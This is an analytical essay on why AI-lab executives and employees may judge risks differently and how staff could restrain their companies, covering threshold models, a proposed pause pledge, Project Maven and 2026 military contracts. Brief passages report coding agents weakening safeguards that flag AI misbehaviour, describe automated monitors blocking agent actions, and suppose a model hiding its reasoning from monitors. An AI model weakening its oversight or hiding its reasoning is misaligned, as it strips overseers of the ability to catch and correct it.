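| Nurses | 19.1% | 11.5% | 7.6 points |
| Physicians | 17.0% | 16.1% | 0.9 points |

The researchers' explanation is that most physicians in senior management still treat patients, while other senior managers usually stop bedside work when promoted. This counts against ego as the main cause. Nobody has shown that doctors who become managers are humbler than nurses who do, and both have budgets to meet. The most obvious difference between them is how much patient care they still see for themselves.

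Frontline staff also seem to have been better judges of safety than senior managers. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* compared survey answers at 91 hospitals with records of possible safety failures, such as complications that good care might have prevented. Hospitals where frontline staff thought well of the safety climate had fewer of these possible failures, but senior managers' opinions did not predict them. *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China* found a similar pattern by job. Managers gave the fewest problematic answers (7.45%) and physicians gave the most (10.19%).

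Sending managers to the front line more often, an obvious remedy for filtered information, made performance worse on average when Tucker and Singer (2014) tested it at 19 randomly selected hospitals in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*. For 18 months, senior managers watched staff at work, asked for their ideas and helped them fix problems. The programme went better where somebody senior was responsible for getting each problem solved, and where staff started with the easy ones. An AI executive who sat in on every safety meeting might likewise learn a great deal without changing anything, so filtered information can be a real cause of the gap without being the only thing that needs fixing.

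Boeing had a similar gap. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress ordered a review by outside experts, who reported in February 2024. They drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents. Their report to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, described a "disconnect" on safety culture between senior management and everyone else. Boeing employees who check aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation, as Koenig (2024) reported, and constant changes to safety procedures had confused staff. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

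The panel's finding best fits the explanation that Boeing's executives received filtered information, though management partly caused the filtering. If employees keep quiet because they expect punishment, executives' ignorance results from how the company treats people who speak up. The panel did not measure anyone's ego, and its finding doesn't mean that the executives cared less about crashes.

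### How to tell the explanations apart at an AI lab

OpenAI and Anthropic employees told Axios that their executives were out of touch with the risks and would put profits first. The first complaint is about ego or filtered information, and the second is about incentives. These problems need different remedies, because better reporting would help an executive who hasn't heard the bad news but not one who has heard it and needs the revenue.

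Feynman's slips of paper would still be a good test. A lab could ask executives and staff to write down privately the chance that a particular release will cause serious harm, before and after they read the same risk report. If the executives' estimates rose to match the staff's, poor information had caused the gap. If the two groups gave the same estimate but disagreed about releasing the model, the cause would be incentives or preferences, as with Mira and Tom. If executives still gave much lower estimates after reading the report, overconfidence would become a more likely explanation.

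Even then, the cause might be selection rather than power, since boards may prefer confident candidates. *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* examines this possibility using an option measure like Malmendier and Tate's.

Anthropic has most of what the test requires, because its chief executive and at least 200 employees read the same unredacted Risk Report. No lab appears to have published such estimates by rank.

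Private documents are the next best evidence, because they weren't written for the public. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of them public. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He may have been sincerely worried about Google, personally ambitious, or making a pitch to Musk, who was rich and known to distrust Google. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever objected to a plan that might have given Musk absolute control of the technology, and asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. The emails show that OpenAI's founders worried about one another's wish for control, but not whether that wish ever led anyone to underrate a danger.

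### Ambitious researchers and worried executives

Researchers have egos too, and a scientist's reputation may rest on a model or a training method. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (Mayiwar, Løhre and colleagues, 2025) replicated an earlier finding that people who want status more tend to be more overconfident. An ambitious young researcher may want status at least as much as a chief executive who already has it.

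The Shuttle engineers weren't all cautious either. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the main engines, put the chance of an engine failure ending a mission at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at the NASA centre that oversaw the work said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The engineers closest to the engine were the most optimistic, perhaps because they had designed it or because their employer sold it, and staff who train a model are in much the same position.

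Some AI executives were also worried long before most of their employees had thought about the subject. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If Leo Gao is right that most of his OpenAI colleagues don't take extinction seriously, executives there may be more worried than employees, the reverse of the pattern at NASA.

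But a person can think that AI is very dangerous and still be overconfident about their own lab. The executives in Malmendier and Tate's theory overrate their own projects in particular. An AI executive with the same fault might put the chance of a global disaster at 25% and privately assume that some other company would cause it.

This matters because many founders defend their companies by arguing that a rival would be worse. Suppose a careful lab's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 3% chance. If the careful lab's release stops the rival from releasing its own model, the risk falls from 3% to 2%. If the rival releases its model anyway, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to about 4.9%. The argument depends on how much a lab's presence changes what its rivals do, which is very hard to know and easy for a founder to overestimate.

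Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own lab, and Musk later founded xAI to compete with both. They can't all be right that their own company is the most responsible. Employees can't settle who is right, because many believe the same about their own employer, as Coxon found at Anthropic.

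## Why might employees restrain their company, and what could stop them?

An AI lab still needs people to build, test and run its models, so its employees could in principle prevent a dangerous deployment by refusing to help with it. For this to work, somebody has to notice the danger, enough colleagues have to hear about it and care, and they have to complain, refuse or leave. Losing their help also has to hurt the company more than a delay would. Even then, executives could pay the objectors to stay or give the work to someone else instead of making the model safer.

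### Who notices a danger, and what is a refusal worth?

The people who train and test a model usually see its faults first, and executives learn about most of them from those people's reports. Outsiders are in a worse position. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which tests AI models from outside the labs, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

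As labs automate their monitoring, however, employees may see less of the danger themselves. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026 and found that a monitoring system had blocked about 1 in 47,000. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, but human reviewers see only the 50 or so that software selects as most urgent. Such systems can also fail. In October OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

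When employees object, their leverage depends on how much executives expect to lose by ignoring them. Suppose that delaying a model would cost a lab $500 million, and that each researcher who quit would cost it $5 million in lost work and recruitment. Executives who think only about money should delay the model if they expect resignations to cost more than the delay. That would take threats to quit from more than 100 researchers if executives believe all of them, or more than 200 if executives think half are bluffing.

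Losing researchers hurts labs. Axios reported that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month. Research depends on trust and shared knowledge, so frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay. The companies also keep paying to recruit from the same small group.

But executives can sometimes end a threat by paying employees more, without changing what the employees objected to. The journalist Garrison Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google gave them and their staff higher salaries and more stock, and they stayed.

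### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a failing organisation, leaving it ("exit") and complaining from within ("voice"). Voice works better when exit is a plausible threat, because a manager can safely ignore someone with nowhere else to go. AI researchers have many other places to work, which ought to make executives listen to them.

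Easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which were losing freight to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained most effectively, switched first. After that, the railways had little reason to improve, since the government covered their losses. An AI lab could face a similar problem if its most worried researchers can easily find work at a more careful rival and investors keep supplying money.

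Executives also learn very little from a quiet departure. Researchers change labs so often that a manager can attribute almost any resignation to a better offer. Jacob Coxon publicly explained why he was leaving Anthropic, but most people who change jobs don't.

Employees can also stay and withhold their best work. Google DeepMind's UK staff, who voted in 2026 to unionise, have considered what they call "research strikes". Lovely quotes a Guardian report that strikers would avoid work likely to significantly improve Gemini and other core products, but would carry on with minor updates so that nobody noticed. Secrecy would protect the strikers, but the union would have to announce the strike, at least in general terms, to win concessions from executives.

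### Why people wait for others to go first

An engineer who refuses alone may lose her job and delay the release by only a week. If 200 refuse together, the company probably can't replace them all. Many people might therefore refuse if enough others did, but would never go first.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to refuse to work on a release, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with a threshold of 0 refuses alone. The one with a threshold of 1 sees this and joins, which brings in the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have refused.

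If the employee with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first employee would still refuse, but nobody else would act after seeing only one refusal. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of people who refuse would fall from 100 to one. An outsider would probably think the first workforce was full of rebels and the second was content.

The spread of thresholds can matter as much as the average. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, the process stops after about four people. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins. A survey could therefore measure the average level of concern at a lab accurately without showing whether its staff would act.

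The model also helps explain why staff can be quiet for years and then act almost unanimously within days, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. But it assumes that people can see what others have done. At a large lab, an engineer who would object if ten colleagues did may never learn that ten already have.

### A pledge to walk out together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* is a May 2026 proposal intended to let employees act together so that no one has to go first. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every leading lab made the same promise. The proposal leaves both numbers open. Signers could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but do only safety research. The idea came partly from the example of synthetic biologists who agreed to stop working towards "mirror life",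 organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

The pledge would work well in Granovetter's second workforce, where only one person refused. If we consider only that company and set *N* at 50, anyone with a threshold of 49 or less can sign, because the pledge takes effect only if at least 49 others sign too. Fifty people have such thresholds, so they all stop work. The person with a threshold of 50 then joins them, followed by the person with a threshold of 51, and so on until all 100 have stopped.

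Signers would give their real names and prove where they work, but the website would publish the names only if the pledge took effect. Until then it would show how many people had signed at each lab, with the labs' names replaced by letters. According to the proposal, even these totals would impress the public more than an open letter does, because the signers have agreed to a personal sacrifice. That argument is weaker if *N* is so high that the pledge will probably never take effect, because people can then sign it without expecting to give up anything.

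The choice of labs may be the hardest part. The labs suggested in the proposal are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the pledge would fail if any one of them fell short. If each lab had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would is 0.8^7, or about 21%. Without the two Chinese companies it would be about 33%. A frightening accident would bring in signers at every lab at once, so the chances aren't really independent, but a single lab with very few worried staff could still block the pledge.

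*Pacing the Frontier* gives some idea of how likely that is. On its first day, hundreds of people signed it at Anthropic and hundreds at OpenAI, but only 62 at Meta and apparently none at xAI. If the same people signed a pledge with *N* set at 100, it would fail, and fewer would probably promise to stop work.

A year-long pause that left out the reluctant labs could let them overtake the leaders. A commenter on the proposal estimated that the labs he considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind. Researchers in China might also face government scrutiny and punishments worse than losing a job.

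The organisers would have practical difficulties too. According to the proposal, there is probably no way to check a work email address without some risk that the employer finds out, and a leak would expose people who had signed only because they expected secrecy. The proposal also recommends first surveying staff on what they would agree to, and this survey would probably need approval from a university's ethics board or something similar.

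Many researchers would also risk their right to live in the United States. About two-thirds of the country's top AI talent studied elsewhere, according to figures cited in the proposal. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, but those on visas such as the H-1B would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

Their legal position would also be uncertain. US labour law protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and may not protect a walkout over danger to the public. If executives joined, the pledge might look like an agreement between competitors to hold back their products, which antitrust law restricts.

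Nothing would force signers to keep their promise, either. Publishing their names might shame them into stopping work, but it would also tell every employer who had signed. Each signer would have some reason to wait a day and see whether the others stopped.

The author thinks a failed pledge would still be useful as evidence that governments can't rely on researchers to restrain the industry. Whether it would be evidence of that depends on why the pledge failed. People might refuse to sign because they don't want a pause, or because they don't trust the website.

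### Who is left when worried staff resign?

Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees are worried about catastrophic risk. Each year, 30% of the worried employees and 10% of the others leave, and the company doesn't replace anyone who leaves.

| | Worried staff | Other staff | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| After one year | 210 | 630 | 25% |
| After two years | 147 | 567 | 21% |
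| After five years | 50 | 413 | 11% |

Every year, the ratio of worried to other staff falls to 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 78%, of what it was.

Real labs have been growing, so recruitment may matter more than resignations. If this lab doubles to 2,000 people over the two years, it needs 1,286 recruits. If 10% of them are worried, the share across the company falls to about 14%. If 30% are, it falls only to about 27%, and if half are, it rises to about 40%. (These figures ignore recruits who leave during the two years.)

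Even a few resignations can make the remaining employees much less likely to restrain their company, because the people who resign over safety are probably also the most willing to object alone. If the employee with a threshold of 0 leaves Granovetter's first workforce, nobody refuses to work on the release, although 99 of the 100 people are still there.

In 2024, OpenAI lost safety staff faster than in the example. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, estimated in August that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and described it as "people sort of individually giving up". He also said that people focused on AGI safety were increasingly marginalised, and that some felt unable to publish research on its risks. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that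 the company was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate crucial.

Thirty people would have been about 4% of the 770 who worked at OpenAI in November 2023, so their departure can't have changed the average opinion there much. Losing people who knew what to look for probably mattered more. Kokotajlo said that some who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

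OpenAI's safety work has grown again since then. EconoTimes reported that the workweeks OpenAI staff contributed to safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. This is good evidence that the exodus did not start a permanent decline. But workweeks only measure effort, and an engineer whom managers moved to safety after an accident may be less willing to challenge them than Kokotajlo was. Nobody appears to have published a newer count comparable to Kokotajlo's.

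The industry as a whole also lost fewer safety researchers than OpenAI did, because some moved to other labs. Jan Leike went to Anthropic, as did John Schulman before he joined Thinking Machines. Such moves could still increase overall danger if they leave the least careful lab with nobody to object, since one careless lab may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### How a company can act against its employees' wishes

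Leo Gao described his OpenAI colleagues in a comment on an essay about how a reckless company could be made up entirely of responsible people. In the essay's opening example, releasing a model has a 5% chance of destroying the world, and holding it back has a 10% chance of bankrupting the company. Shareholders lose everything in either disaster, so a company that considers only their money should release the model. Its employees would presumably rather risk having to look for new jobs. The essay describes several ways the company could release the model anyway, but makes no claim about how important each one is at real labs.

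A company can avoid resistance from employees by hiring people who won't object. They may doubt the danger, dislike confrontation or badly need the job. This can happen without anyone planning it, because interviewers who want someone who will fit in may prefer cheerful candidates to worried ones.

Dividing up information could also stop employees from restraining their company. For example, one team might know that a new model sometimes hides its reasoning, a second that the company's monitoring relies on reading that reasoning, and a third that the release plan relies on the monitoring. Each team could think its own part was manageable, even though anyone who knew all three facts would want to stop. This can happen even if nobody wants to deceive staff, because labs have good reasons to restrict information, such as protecting their models from thieves. Anthropic shows its full Risk Report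 to at least 200 employees, which should make this less likely there.

Coding agents may also be reducing contact between teams. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that attendance had fallen at several teams' office hours, where researchers get help with their experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main channels for technical help. An engineer who asks an agent for help has one less reason to talk to a colleague who might share her worries.

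A company can also deal with objectors one at a time. If an engineer refuses to prepare the release, her manager can ask someone else. Each engineer knows this, so each may decide that refusing would sacrifice a career for nothing, even if all 100 of them would refuse as a group. According to the essay, a lone refusal still has some effect, because finding a replacement takes time and the replacement will probably be less skilled.

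The company can get a safety team's members to leave without dismissing them, by giving the team too little money or influence. Gao wrote that most of the people worried about extinction who left OpenAI did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. This fits the essay's account, though people also feel sidelined when their managers honestly judge other work more useful.

Another commenter replied to the essay that many employees aren't trapped. Like the Anthropic staff Coxon described, they support their company because they think a worse one would take its place. The commenter considered this motive at least as important as the essay's explanation, and thought it may be sensible if the company really would use its power well. But Kokotajlo told Goldman that what seems reasonable inside a lab depends on the majority view and people's incentives, so he wasn't surprised when labs concluded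 that their winning would be good for humanity.

These two explanations call for different remedies. Better information, secret ballots and protection from dismissal would help trapped employees, but loyal employees could have all of these and go on working as before.

The proposed pledge could help tell the two groups apart. Employees who keep working only because a worse company would otherwise take the lead ought to be willing to sign, since they would have to stop only if their rivals' staff stopped too. Those who refused even if their signatures would reliably be kept secret would more likely want AI soon, or doubt that their rivals would stop.

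### Leaving to start a rival

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction, including its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Employees who leave over safety can therefore add another company to the race they were worried about.

Anthropic's effect on the overall risk is hard to judge. It published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months. But it also competes with both of them for customers, chips and researchers, which gives all three a reason to hurry. Hirschman's theory suggests that its founding may also have weakened restraint at OpenAI, which lost some of the people best able to argue for caution, though nobody knows how much they would have achieved by staying.

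Employees who found a company also become executives. Amodei now has to raise money, satisfy shareholders and respond to rivals' releases, just as the leaders he used to work for do. If money and power make executives less cautious, starting a new lab exposes some of the most determined critics to the same influences.

Other start-ups have had trouble keeping their founders. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta, and four co-founders of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines left within a year, according to Axios. One of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

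### How long will labs need their researchers?

Lovely argues that researchers' power is near its peak because they are trying to automate their own jobs. They can influence what a lab does as long as it can't replace them. Once AI can do all AI research, the lab can buy more chips instead of hiring people. In spring 2026, he expected this to happen in 2027 or later. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

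The labs' own figures show rapid change. Fortune reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. By August Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

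| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI's 2–4 hour research tasks that agents completed without help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI's 4–8 hour research tasks that agents completed without help | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

These figures are rougher than they look. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and one Claude model judged how far another had automated them. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. Success also varied widely by task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing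 code to run finished models.

More automation doesn't necessarily reduce employees' leverage. If an engineer ships eight times as much code with Claude's help, her resignation could reduce the company's output by eight times as much as before. That would happen if she were the only person who understood the project well enough to direct the agents. If a colleague could take over her agents in an afternoon, her resignation would have little effect.

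An OpenAI survey is consistent with both possibilities. EconoTimes reported that the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. This implies that six people with agents are about as useful as ten without them, so agents make each of the six about two-thirds more useful. The company could value those six more, or decide that it can manage without the other four. The question was hypothetical, and respondents presumably assumed they would keep their own jobs.

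Scarce human judgement may become more valuable for a time. OpenAI expects researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks. It reported in September that people still set research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model. Agents did very little high-level planning, and they needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

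Suppose a project takes 100 days of human work, and agents learn to do 80 days' worth of it ten times faster. The project now takes 28 days, 20 of which are human work. Someone who refuses to do that work can hold up a project that would otherwise finish within a month. But if agents can do 99 days' worth, the project takes about 11 days and needs only one day of human work, which the company can probably find someone to do. Employees' leverage might therefore last through most of the automation and then disappear quite suddenly.

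A partial walkout may also slow research less than its organisers hope. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that making labour about five times faster would only double the speed of AI progress. If the same relationship held in reverse, halving labour would slow progress by about a quarter. AI agents would also keep running during a walkout, and by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was already using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

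The people whose judgement is still scarce will probably be few and senior. A small group can coordinate more easily than a thousand employees, but executives can also pay its members more and choose them more carefully. Some members may be executives themselves.

Research judgement is becoming easier to automate. Anthropic showed its models research sessions that had been about to go wrong and asked for the next step. In 64% of cases, its Mythos Preview model chose a better step than the researcher had, up from 51% for a model from November 2025, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. The test favours the models because it compares them with people who were making a mistake, so the improvement between models is more informative than the 64%.

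Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders who want to seize power have always needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that did these people's jobs would remove that restraint. The paper lists the heads of AI companies among those who might exploit this. Most lab employees would presumably refuse to help with a coup, whereas many already help with releases that some colleagues consider reckless. Automating their work would therefore remove a stronger safeguard against a coup than against a hasty release. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse some orders, but the executives this was meant to restrain might control the training.

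Axios found that some researchers already expect their bargaining power to shrink. That could encourage them to make demands about safety while they still can, or equally to earn as much as possible first and avoid quarrels with management. A financial adviser to newly rich technology workers said that even those with a lot of stock often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended.

Lovely doesn't expect employees to turn their companies away from automating AI research, since that is what the companies want most. He thinks they have much more influence over narrower decisions, such as whether to sign a military contract. Google DeepMind's union supporters want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. The right to refuse would be worth little to someone whose work an AI could do. An ethics body could still be useful in that case if Google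 kept it going, but the ethics board Google promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014 met only once.

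## What have employees changed at AI companies?

AI employees won their best-known victory in 2018, when Google gave up its part in Project Maven after months of staff protest. The Pentagon programme uses AI to analyse drone footage. Employees have since tried to influence other military contracts, OpenAI's position on regulation and how fast Anthropic develops new models. Some of the changes that followed might have happened anyway, and executives can later reverse those that employees did cause.

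### Google and Project Maven

Google signed an 18-month contract for Maven in September 2017. Maven's software picked out objects such as vehicles and buildings in drone video to help analysts find targets. Google tried to keep its involvement quiet by working through another contractor, according to The Intercept (2018), and it became public only in March 2018. Staff then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a strict policy against building warfare technology, according to CBS News' *Google Employees Demand Company Stop Work On U.S. Military Project*.

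*Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (Bergen, 2018) reports that by June more than 4,000 people had signed the letter and at least a dozen had resigned. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly 5% signed.

Google's executives had apparently hoped to expand the work. They told staff the contract was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept found that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Google's cloud division also wanted JEDI, a Pentagon computing contract worth billions. On 1 June the head of that division, Diane Greene, told her staff there would be "no follow-on to Maven". A week later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

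Greene said that Maven had always been an 18-month contract, implying that it had simply expired. But Google expected $250 million a year from the work and would probably have renewed the contract if nobody had objected. Bad publicity and a letter from more than 700 academics may also have influenced Google. Even so, Maven is the best evidence that employees at an AI company changed an executive decision.

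The employees still got less than they had asked for. Google kept working on Maven until March 2019 instead of cancelling it, and did not rule out other military work. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for JEDI, saying that the contract might conflict with its new principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. Google may have given up its chance at a very large contract because of the principles, or it may have used them as a respectable reason to leave a competition it expected to lose.

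### What happened to Maven after Google left

The project continued after Google left, and it still used Google's technology. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which a senior Google executive told staff that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book about the project, the Maven team also kept using the algorithms Google had supplied, which a different company maintained. That ended in early 2020, when Apple bought the company and stopped its work on Maven.

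Microsoft and Amazon took on some of the work, and Palantir, a data analysis company, built the software platform the armed forces now use for Maven. One person who worked on the project said it "brought Palantir back to life", because the company's Pentagon business had been shrinking. By May 2025, the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

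The protest may have slowed Maven, but it is unclear by how much or whether the delay did any good. One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, arguing that the AI would have been ready in time to prevent the strike if the work had not fallen behind. That is a guess, and more than half of the software's detections in Maven's early trials were wrong. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people who say such systems will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, since better software can spot civilians but can also lead commanders to order more strikes.

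Google removed its promise not to use AI for weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it and a few weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration (AFP, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the new principles, cited global competition over AI as part of the background and argued that democracies should lead. Google now promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. An engineer who objected to a weapons project could once have shown that it broke the promise, but now she would have to persuade executives that they had weighed the benefits wrongly.

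A lab's published policies may restrain it less over time, as the employees who pushed for them leave. The 4,000 signers had no way to enforce the promise they had won, and many had presumably left by the time the company removed it in 2025. The company had also hired tens of thousands of people who took no part in the protest.

### Military use in 2026

Anthropic was the first leading lab to put its models on the US military's classified networks, and Maven's platform came to rely on Claude. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" of Claude and to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which it had previously done only to foreign companies.

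The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time. In late February, staff at both companies published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to reject the two uses that Anthropic had refused. The signers wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that its rival would accept the terms, and that this could work only while staff didn't know what their counterparts thought, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. This is similar to Granovetter's point that people who would act together may stay quiet because they don't know about one another.

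The letter had just over 200 signatures on its first evening, and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported nearly 900 by 10 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* gives a final total of almost 1,000 for the two companies together, while Lovely gives nearly 1,000 for Google alone and over 100 for OpenAI.

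Even the highest count is about 0.5% of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees and a little over 1% of OpenAI's staff. The share at Alphabet is about a tenth of the share who signed the Maven letter. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Maven letter circulated for months, while the 2026 letter had only days to influence the negotiations.

Some of the support came from senior people. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. Dean then joined more than 30 people from Google and OpenAI in a court brief backing Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

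OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Nolan wrote that OpenAI had "seemingly" accepted the terms Anthropic rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

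On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company's CEO, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), the signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents. They wanted a complete refusal because classified networks have no connection to the outside, so Google could not check how the military was using its models. Their argument, as summarised in The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, was that "trust us" would be the only safeguard.

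The letter may have come too late to affect the decision. Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* notes that when the letter appeared, one news report already said Google and the Pentagon had reached an agreement. Within days, as the employees had feared, Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). SpaceX (which owns xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and others made similar agreements.

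A Google spokeswoman said that the company remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This is nearly what the February signers had asked for, but a statement to a newspaper doesn't bind the Pentagon. Limiting AI to lawful uses also does little to restrict surveillance. In a leaked memo quoted by Lovely, Anthropic's Dario Amodei explained that the government can legally buy private data about citizens, including their movements, and use AI to build profiles of them.

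Google employees had won in 2018 but lost in 2026. Current and former staff told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and heavy spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. Refusing government work had also become riskier for the company. In 2018 Google gave up a $9 million contract and the prospect of a larger one, but the government did not punish it. In 2026 its executives had just watched the government blacklist Anthropic. A DeepMind researcher described employees' leverage as the ability to make a controversial project more trouble than it is worth. By that standard, the same amount of protest would achieve much less in 2026.

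Anthropic was the only leading lab to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and the refusal came from its chief executive. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers later complicated its efforts to reach a deal, but does not explain how. They may have made it harder for executives to compromise, which would be influence even though it never appeared in a petition.

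### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

After the letters failed, DeepMind's UK staff tried to gain a formal role in decisions. Their campaign had begun in February 2025, when Google dropped its promise about weapons. In spring 2026, 98% of voters backed seeking recognition for two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Only existing members of the Communication Workers Union could vote, although several headlines presented this as a vote by DeepMind's staff to unionise. Union members usually want their employer to recognise their union, so the 98% is weak evidence of what other staff wanted.

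Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily in May but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The Communication Workers Union called the same decision a "historic first" in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The talks did not produce an agreement. A union officer said management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

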